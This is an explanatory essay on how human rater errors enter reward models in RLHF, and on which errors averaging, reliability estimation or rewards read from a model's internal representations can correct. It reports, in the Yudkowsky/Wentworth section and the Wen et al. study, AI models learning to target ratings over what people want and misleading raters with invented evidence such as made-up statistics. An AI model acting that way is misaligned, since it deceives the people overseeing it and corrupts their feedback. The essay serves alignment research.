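# Individual rater errors, errors shared across training text, and which of them a reward read from a model's internal representations can correct

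## Rater labels, training text and rewards read from inside a model

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly by paying people to judge the models' answers. A second opinion can fix a mistake that only one rater makes, but hiring more raters of the same sort just repeats a mistake that nearly all of them make. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have discussed rewarding a model according to its own concept of truth or harm instead of asking a person about each answer. The model has probably formed such concepts by learning from an enormous body of text, so how much this would help depends on which of the raters' mistakes the text shares.

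### From text to reward

The first stage of training is called pretraining. The developer trains a neural network on trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and code to predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody labels anything at this stage. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge. For example, to predict the word that follows "for rheumatoid arthritis, take methotrexate once a", a network must have learned something about methotrexate.

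A pretrained network can continue any text, which is some way from answering questions well. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model itself, that gives every answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters to the rater's choice:

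$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 gives A about an 88% chance. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual picks most likely. With enough data on a pair, the gap between the scores settles at the log-odds of the raters' choice, so if 80% of them pick A, then A leads by ln 4, or about 1.4, whether or not those raters are right.

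During the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process covers far more answers than any group of raters could review. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the reward model as the channel through which preferences enter this part of training, and the raters' mistakes enter through it too.

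### What a probe reads

A language model turns each token in a sentence into a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and revises the list at every layer. Patterns in these lists, the model's internal representations, track features of the text's subject. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models represent features such as a user's characteristics and the harmfulness of a request, sometimes even when the model cannot describe the concept accurately. The usual explanation is that hidden facts about the world shape what people write, so a model that tracks them predicts the writing better.

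A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that a given concept applies. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the network already represents the concept, a modest number of examples should be enough to find it.

A successful probe shows that the information it reads is present in the network, but people often infer more than that. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts how Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels to test whether a probe could memorise them, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's own learning and not what the network encodes. A network may also carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour, which Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for by deleting the information and checking whether the behaviour changed.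 Memorisation is the bigger concern for a reward, because a reward has to judge the given answer correctly whether or not the network acts on the same information.

An internal-representation reward replaces the reward model's score with a probe's output. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built one to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Their probes read a frozen copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B and score the model's attempts to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, and reinforcement learning then trains the model on those scores. The full system cut hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model initially making fewer false claims; the rest depended on probes that flag doubtful claims and prompt the model to fix them. No person rated the outputs, but the probes learned from examples that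 another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had labelled after searching the web.

Some methods use even fewer human labels, or none. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier method that answers yes-no questions from a network's activations without supervision. Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a text reward model without annotators by treating the real continuation of a web page as the better answer and a continuation from elsewhere in the same batch as the worse one. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* applies the idea to images with text and reads the reward from a linear probe, though it still uses one labelled benchmark to choose which layer to probe. A probe can therefore need very few human labels, but it still depends on the training text, because everything it reads came from that text.

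### Three mistakes about medicine

Suppose a company hires raters to compare a chatbot's medical answers. Near the end of a long shift, one of them recognises the correct answer but accidentally clicks on the other. This error is idiosyncratic because other people judging the same pair mostly don't make it, and nobody could have predicted it from the two answers. If the company collects a few more votes on the pair, the correct answer will usually win.

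Next, the chatbot tells a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The correct schedule is once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. MHRA's *Methotrexate once weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), a notice from the British medicines regulator, announced measures to prevent this overdose. Raters with no knowledge of pharmacology approve the answer because it is fluent, people take most tablets daily, and some cancer patients do take methotrexate daily. Since these raters all make the mistake for much the same reasons, adding a hundred more like them would only make the vote look more decisive. A pool-wide error is a mistake that most of the hired raters make even though much of the training text is correct. In this case, textbooks, package leaflets and the regulator's own pages give the correct schedule.

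The last case is a corpus-wide error, a mistake that raters share with most of the relevant training text. Suppose someone had trained a language model in 1981 and asked it for the main cause of stomach ulcers. The raters would have favored the answer "stress", and much of the text would have contained the same answer. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), stress and lifestyle were considered the major causes of ulcers when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982. The bacterium causes more than 90% of ulcers in the duodenum and up to 80% of those in the stomach. Pool-wide and corpus-wide errors are both shared errors, but the training text contains a correction only for pool-wide ones.

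(The real history is messier than the textbook version. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, find that mid-century researchers mostly treated excess acid as the working hypothesis and increasingly favoured several causes at once, with stress among them. Nor is stress entirely innocent. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported a prospective study by Susan Levenstein in which high stress more than doubled the odds of an ulcer, even after controlling for the bacterium and for smoking. The US government's current patient guidance, NIDDK's *Symptoms & Causes of Peptic Ulcers (Stomach or Duodenal Ulcers)*, lists the bacterium and anti-inflammatory painkillers as the most common causes. So the error, stated carefully, was to take stress for the *main* cause and to leave out an infection.)

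A shared error is shared by a particular group, and the ulcer case shows that the group can change while the error stays the same. Researchers first reported the link between the bacterium and ulcers in 1983. Twelve years later, 72% of the American public still had not heard of it, according to CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease*. Raters drawn from that public in 1995 would probably have kept approving "stress" as the cause long after medical journals had abandoned it. If the corpus contained enough recent medicine, the error that was corpus-wide in 1981 had become pool-wide by 1995, even though most of the public had not changed its mind. In a pool of gastroenterologists, the same mistake would by then have been an individual error.

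### Yudkowsky's point 20

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an inaccurate description of what people want.

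The second half of the argument is that the best predictor of what raters will choose is a theory of raters that includes their mistakes. A reward model that gave the daily methotrexate answer a low score would predict the labels worse than one that gave it a high score, so training a model to fit the labels better also trains it to reproduce the error. A bigger network and more data from the same pool do not help, and may well make the problem worse. The argument does not apply to misclicks, because they follow no pattern in the answers that a model could learn. Yudkowsky also claims that an AI which perfectly maximised such a reward would kill its raters. That conclusion needs further premises about what strong optimisation does, and one can accept the point about learning without it.

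Eli Tyre found point 20 hard to follow and asked John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, to explain it. Their exchange became *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). In it, Tyre asks whether an AI would learn a decent concept of happiness from a trillion examples of situations that he would call happy. Wentworth answers that it would, but that it would not need the trillion examples, "or even any labelled examples at all", because ordinary unsupervised training would be enough.

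Wentworth then distinguishes having a concept from aiming at it. An AI may organise some of its thinking around human happiness while its planning pursues something else, which he expects to be the rating process. When high ratings and human happiness diverge during training, training rewards the ratings. Wentworth adds that Yudkowsky would reject even the claim that the AI forms the concept. That fits point 33 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky holds that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts at all.

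In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth explains why he expects neural networks to learn human-like concepts without labels. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world favours certain concepts, that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly these, and that they are mostly the ones people already use. One piece of evidence is how babies learn words. An image of a million bits can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting images into apples and everything else. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so picking out the right rule by brute force would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled images, but a baby needs only one or two. The baby must therefore have ruled out most of the possible rules before learning the word "apple". If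 the structure of the world is what ruled them out, a neural network should be left with a similar set.

The baby shows that some learner narrows things down this far, but a network could learn just as quickly and still arrive at different concepts. Probes that find recognisable concepts inside language models are better evidence that networks learn the concepts people use, at least for those people have thought to look for. Wentworth is unsure how natural a concept happiness is. "The correct dose of a drug" is probably an easier case.

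### Rewarding the concept instead of the label

In the methotrexate example, the raters approve the daily dose, so the reward model learns to score it highly. But the network was trained on a lot of text that gives the weekly dose, and it very likely represents that dose as correct. RLHF would then reward the network for writing something that its own representations mark as false. A reward read from those representations would favor the weekly dose without any rater having to learn pharmacology.

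Wentworth had described a plan of this general shape in 2020, in an essay called "Alignment by Default". A large model first learns from unlabelled data, and a much rougher set of human data then picks out which of its concepts to use. The labels have an easier job there, since they only have to locate a concept that already exists. (Wentworth does not propose a *reward* in the dialogue, however. Given really good access to a model's internals, he would skip the reward and set the concept directly as the target of the model's planning.)

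A probe meant to find a model's representation of truth can find a different concept instead. A model trained on human writing presumably also represents what people tend to believe, which matches the truth for most sentences. If the people who choose the probe's examples would also have approved the methotrexate answer, their examples may lead the probe to "what a layperson would accept", and the reward would then repeat the raters' error.

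The 1981 model has a different problem, which no choice of examples would fix. It could have a good concept of truth and still count "stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers" as true. Wentworth's argument is about which concepts a learner forms, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner will judge particular sentences correctly. The two are easy to confuse because the usual examples are things like apples, which anyone can see, while the cause of an ulcer was harder to observe. Even in 1981, the text was not unanimous about that cause. Decades earlier, Freedberg and Barron had identified spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but hardly anyone followed up their study, which Radomski and colleagues describe as small and inconclusive. A model of the time would have had Freedberg and Barron's paper in its corpus, along with far more papers about acid.

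## Which errors averaging removes

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 10, and rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the score $y_{ij}$. The score has four parts:

$$y_{ij} = T_i + b_i + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the score the answer deserves, and $b_i$ is the average error of the whole pool on that answer. The rater's own habits add $c_{ij}$, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that would differ if the same person scored the same answer again. Say the answer that prescribes daily methotrexate deserves a 1 and the pool gives it an 8 on average. One rater is generous and would normally give it a 9, but she is tired and gives it a 6. Then $b_i$ is 7, $c_{ij}$ is 1 and $e_{ij}$ is −3. Over the whole pool, $c$ and $e$ average to zero, so the mean of many scores approaches $T_i + b_i$, which is 8 in this example.

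*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), illustrates bias with a team whose rifle shots all land in the same spot away from the bull's-eye. An onlooker could predict where the next shot will land, which is what Yudkowsky meant by calling rater errors predictable. Noise is the scatter of the shots, and the book divides it into three types. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives an example of each: judges differ in how harshly they sentence overall (level noise), underwriters price one particular policy differently (pattern noise), and a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion noise). Level and pattern noise make up $c_{ij}$, and occasion noise is $e_{ij}$. These terms can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating has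 to do with the person's performance.

Bias matches $b_i$ less closely, because $b_i$ is the pool's error on a single item, while people often report bias as one average over many items. Raters who score confident wrong answers 3 points too high and cautious right answers 3 points too low can have an average bias of zero, but averaging more votes removes neither error.

The errors that averaging removes also depend on what is averaged. Asking the same rater ten times removes only occasion noise. Asking for comparisons instead of scores removes level noise without adding raters, since a generous rater is generous to both answers. Removing pattern noise requires averaging over different raters.

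### The effective number of raters

Let each rater's error have variance $s^2$ across items, and let the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean of $n$ errors is the sum of their $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

More raters shrink the second term in the brackets and leave the first alone. If the raters work separately and differ only in their habits and their luck, all that their errors have in common is $b_i$, so the floor $r s^2$ is just the variance of $b_i$. (A pool that scores every answer one point too high has another error that averaging can't remove. It doesn't show up in $r$, because a correlation measures only variation around the average.)

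With independent errors, $m$ raters would give a variance of $s^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent raters that the pool is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At a correlation of $r = 0.1$ between raters' errors, ten raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The equivalent number never exceeds $1/r$, here 10.

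In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated this number for people, using three datasets in which 100 annotators had judged each item, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an $r$ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling between about 6 and 12. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the experiment treated the majority vote of the same 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

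Language models that act as judges, a common substitute for raters, do worse. Kohli's nine models, from seven developers, were worth 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations and converted it to about 2.6 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from small open models were worth 3.5 votes. Better models did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 votes.

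The effective number describes the variance of an average, not how often a vote is right. Hossain and colleagues got a higher effective number (3.8) by mixing six frontier models with five weaker ones, but a vote among just the three models above was still more accurate. In another experiment, they reversed the gold labels on a fifth of the pairs, chosen so that a group of judges biased towards one position on the page would be wrong together. The majority was then wrong on almost all of the reversed pairs, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

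### Majority votes

For votes, the classic result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choose between two options, vote independently and are each right with the same probability $p$ above one half, then a larger (odd) group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

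If each voter is independently right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. At $p = 0.4$, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters it is wrong about 98% of the time.

Voters who never speak to each other can still violate the independence assumption. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) that shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot room push separate votes in the same direction. One can restore independence by holding all these common causes fixed, but some of the resulting situations are misleading, and in those each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's theorem needs both independence and competence, which are hard to get together in real decisions.

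Suppose four fifths of items are ordinary, and each rater is right on them 85% of the time. The remaining fifth are misleading, like the methotrexate answer, and each rater is right on them only 10% of the time. Raters vote independently on every item.

| Votes per item | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 2.8% | 75.7% |
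| 11 | 99.7% | 0.03% | 79.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Eleven raters together are right 79.8% of the time, and no number of raters gets past 80%. If their errors were independent across all the items, eleven raters who are each right 70% of the time on average would reach 92%. Instead, the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.43. The raters don't influence each other, so the correlation comes entirely from some items being harder than others for all of them.

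The gain from 70% to 80% fits a result by Krishna Ladha (1992), who showed that a majority still beats a single voter if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. The ceiling fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, in which a very large group is right when the facts available to it point the right way, and half the time when they point neither way. That version also requires situations that favour the truth to be at least as common as equally strong ones that mislead. Without some such condition, voting can reduce accuracy. If 80% of items were ordinary and 20% misleading, and raters were right on 95% of the ordinary items and 45% of the misleading ones, a single rater would score 85% and a very large vote would score 80%.

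Agreement among raters is a poor guide to which items are misleading. In the table's example, 85% of raters agree on a typical ordinary item and 90% agree on a typical misleading one, so the wrong majorities are slightly larger than the right ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, uses disagreement among annotators to identify unreliable labels. That makes sense for close calls and misclicks, but it would give the methotrexate label nearly full weight. Kohli's AI judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

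### Estimating who is reliable

A plain vote counts every rater equally. Weighting raters by track record requires knowing the right answers, and a company that knew them wouldn't need raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from medical records when the patient's true response is unknown.

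Their procedure usually starts from the majority answers. It scores each rater against those answers and records how often the rater gives each label when the answer is supposedly X, Y or Z. Then it revises the answers, giving more weight to raters who scored well, and scores the raters again. The two steps alternate until nothing changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the revision of the answers as

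$$P(\text{answer to } i \text{ is } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m P(\text{label given by rater } m \mid \text{answer is } k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall. For a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally common, this amounts to a weighted vote. A rater who is right with probability $a$, whichever answer is true, gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. One rater with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.94 and outvotes seven raters with 60% accuracy, who have 0.41 each.

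Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' responses are independent given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. Misleading items violate this assumption. Suppose a pharmacist joins the large pool from the table and gets everything right. She agrees with the majority on all the ordinary items and none of the misleading ones, so she agrees with it 80% of the time. A typical rater agrees with the majority on 85% of ordinary items and 90% of misleading ones, or 86% overall. The procedure therefore rates the pharmacist as less reliable than her colleagues and gives her vote a smaller weight. With so many raters, the next round returns the same answers as the first, and the estimate stops changing.

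Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method on the panel of AI judges. On one dataset it was less accurate than a simple majority vote, at 70.7% against 72.0%. Its best result closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority's accuracy and what independent judges would have reached. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires the gold labels, hardly did better.

Several methods for preference training also estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, which adds to the Bradley-Terry model a probability that each annotator reports the label that fits the scores. It can detect someone who consistently picks the worse answer and reverse their labels. But in models that allow for such annotators, reversing every score and every annotator's reliability leaves the observed labels exactly as likely as before. The labels alone are therefore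 not enough to tell whether most annotators pick the better answer or the worse one, so someone has to assume that most are right.

Newer methods model the reliability of individual labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct while it trains the language model, and gives suspicious pairs less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1, which works because most comparisons are reliable and the penalty falls on the minority that don't fit. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a flipped label depend on the item, which is closer to what happens with misleading items. All of these should help with careless or hostile raters. But when 90% of a pool sincerely prefers the daily dose, the pharmacist's correct label is the one that doesn't fit, so it is the one that would lose weight.

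### Asking raters what others will answer

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is the Pennsylvania city they have heard of, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

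To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which case is true, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. A person who leans towards yes treats that as evidence and, by Bayes' rule, puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at $0.9/(0.9+0.6)$, or 60%. That person therefore predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes. A person who has heard of Harrisburg, and so leans towards no, puts the probability at $0.1/(0.1+0.4)$, or 20%, and predicts 66%.

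60% actually say yes and 40% say no, so the average prediction for the "yes" vote is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. That leaves a predicted 27% for "no", which gets 40%. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The predictions have to lie between 60% and 90%, and the actual vote is at one end of that range, so the true answer always does better than predicted.

Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds vote yes, the yes voters are all two-thirds sure and the no voters are all five-sixths sure. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions separate the two questions, because people would expect about 81% to say yes to the first and about 42% to the second.

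Across 490 test items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left less room for surprise. When art professionals were shown a painting worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive paintings are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

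The method could select the pharmacist's answer to the methotrexate question. She expects to be outvoted because she knows that most people think of pills as daily, while the other raters expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If 10% vote for the weekly dose and people expected 5%, the weekly dose wins. But someone in the pool has to know the answer. On items that only 10% of raters get right, a panel of five has no correct vote 59% of the time, and even with a hundred raters, a gap of five percentage points isn't far above chance variation. Prelec and colleagues state that the method finds the best answer given the evidence that respondents have. In a pool of raters asked about ulcers in 1981, almost no one would have given the correct answer, so it could hardly have been surprisingly popular.

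### Allowing for what raters know

If a developer knows in advance where raters are likely to go wrong, it can build that into the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match what they really want. In the test that *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports, where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted models put more value on factual accuracy than standard ones did.A simple adjustment of this general kind would multiply the score gap $r(A) - r(B)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number $k$. At $k = 1$ this is the usual model. At $k = 0$ the rater might as well be flipping a coin, and the label has no effect on the scores. A developer could set $k$ near zero for laypeople judging drug doses, so that their labels stop teaching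 the reward model that the daily dose is good. (They also don't teach it that the weekly dose is better.)

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to learn from the mistaken labels too. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes just hovered between the ball and the camera. Evaluators who watched the video approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. If the developer knows they believed this, their approval is good evidence that people want the ball grasped, so the developer can reward grasping.

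In their model, a person's feedback is a sum over features. Each feature contributes the degree to which the person *believes* it is present, multiplied by how much the person values it. Suppose the features are correctness and fluency, and raters give the daily methotrexate answer 4 points because they believe it is both correct and fluent. They might value correctness at 3 and fluency at 1, or fluency at 4 and correctness at 0, and this label is consistent with both. If they also give 1 point to a fluent answer that they can see is wrong, such as one about a city they know well, then they must value fluency at 1 and correctness at 3. The methotrexate answer is actually fluent but wrong, so it should get 1 point instead of 4.

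In general, the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs about the items they judge span (in the linear algebra sense) all the combinations of features that can occur. If raters saw only answers they believed were both fluent and correct, no number of labels would separate the effect of fluency on their ratings from the effect of correctness.

The calculation requires knowing both what the raters wrongly believe and what is true, and the raters can't supply either. A developer can check the simulation to find out what is true of the robot hand, but for a drug dose somebody has to know pharmacology. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest modelling the raters' beliefs with the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because it may be possible to translate these into the features people think in. The same representations might also supply the knowledge of pharmacology.

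## The mistakes raters make and how widely each is shared

A rater may approve a wrong answer because she is tired, has only three minutes to read it, never studied the subject, or is swayed by how well written it looks. How many of her colleagues would make the same mistake depends largely on the cause. Raters get tired at different times, but a time limit usually applies to all of them, and so does a gap in training if a company hires them all in the same way.

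Researchers often check annotators (people who label data) against the majority of other annotators, as Kohli did, so evidence about slips is much easier to find than evidence about shared errors.

### Fatigue and lapses of attention

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found almost no decline in accuracy as people repeated a task, based on about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking such questions and answers. A person's first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

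These figures cover weeks or months of work, not single sittings, and people could stop whenever they felt tired. Hata and colleagues contrast them with a US Air Force finding that airmen's performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. The jobs behind these figures were also simpler than much of today's rating work, which can require checking a long answer for factual errors.

There is some sign of fatigue within a working session. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) analysed about a million judgments of street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being or a mannequin, each of which took about a second. The odds that an annotator would disagree with the majority fell at first as the session went on, and later rose. But time worked helped much less in predicting disagreements than the annotator's identity did, and the image helped most. Liao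 and colleagues scored their statistical model by how often it gave a random disagreement a higher risk than a random agreement. Adding time worked improved that score by 0.9 percentage points. Adding the annotator's identity improved it by another 7.2 points, and adding the image instead of the annotator improved it by 13.8. On a second dataset, the effect of time worked was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for differences between annotators and images.

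Agreement can also decline over a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. They measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were working on autopilot. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. (A figure of 0.98 makes one wonder whether the students were sitting together, although the procedure called for independent work.)

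The most direct way to find lapses is to give the same person the same item twice without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, did this with 80 items. One annotator kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the changes had no clear direction, as we should expect of idiosyncratic errors. Mood can have a similar effect. A crowd worker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) described days when they would think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is" and mark a borderline tweet as acceptable.

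The evidence on fatigue is thin. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reports finding no figure in the literature for how much fatigue reduces performance on specific tasks, so it uses an assumed one. It is still reasonable to count lapses of attention as idiosyncratic, since two people rarely lose concentration on the same item. Fatigue could produce shared errors if tired people all took the same shortcut, such as approving whatever looks finished, but none of these studies tested for that.

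### Too little time

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how a time limit affects readers' accuracy. Forty-five people who had passed a reading test answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. With 45 seconds to search a passage, they chose the correct one of four options 48.2% of the time. Readers from the same pool with no time limit agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. The gap would be smaller for ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for writing questions that skimmers got wrong.

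On 49.9% of the questions, fewer than three of the five hurried readers found the right answer. Errors that readers don't share could explain a figure that high, since five readers who were each independently right 48.2% of the time would fall short of three correct answers on 53% of questions. Detecting shared error requires comparing how well raters agree with each other to how well they agree with the truth.

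Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report both numbers for computer programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. Each rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, which the researchers established by running a much larger set of tests. If the raters had nothing in common except the truth, the correlation between two of them would be the product of their correlations with it:

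$$0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 0.24$$

The actual correlation between raters was 0.63, so they must have shared something else as well, probably a reliance on simple tests. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results. A rule that approves any program that passes the two simplest tests in the benchmark had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, higher than that of the program's actual correctness. With correctness held fixed, the correlation between two raters is about 0.51. By the formula for correlated errors, no number of such raters would be worth more than about two independent ones.

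Wen and colleagues also gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answers to QuALITY questions, cut down to two options each. Before RLHF, raters approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the experiment. After RLHF, they approved 65% to 70%. Raters who ran out of time and guessed at random would approve about half, so something must have biased them in the same direction. Some of this bias came from invented evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model supported it with made-up statistics.

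Every rater had a time limit, so this experiment can't show how much of the error came from the deadline. The result is also from 2024, with small models. Current models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are presumably harder to find in ten minutes.

A ten-minute limit is realistic. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) describes a rater who had dozens of tasks a day and roughly ten minutes for each. Ten of Google's raters told the newspaper that they faced increasingly tight deadlines, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Many people could be affected, since The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 contract workers on Google's AI projects, although the true figure isn't public.

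A deadline like this leads raters to skip the same slow checks, such as looking up a reference or running a program on an awkward input. Nearly all of them then miss any error that only a slow check would reveal. Adding raters with the same ten minutes would not help much, but giving one rater an hour might.

### Questions outside the rater's field

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for people who rate Google's Gemini models. GlobalLogic, the contractor that employs many of them, had previously told them to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. According to Android Authority's account of the report, the new rules told them not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge and to rate the parts they understood. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor who could previously have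 declined a question about law. It also includes Google's reply that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and reports that raters were now supposed to add a note when a subject was outside their expertise. Such a note would at least let a developer give the label less weight.

Expertise matters even when people are clever and have time. GPQA, a test from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, though they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web. Guessing would have given 25%.

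Ignorance becomes a pool-wide error only when one wrong answer appeals to people who don't know better, as Philadelphia does to people who have never heard of Harrisburg. If the outsiders' wrong answers were spread evenly, so that on every question 34% chose the right option and 22% chose each of the other three, a large enough poll would put the right answer first every time. GPQA's overall scores don't show how often the outsiders favored one wrong answer.

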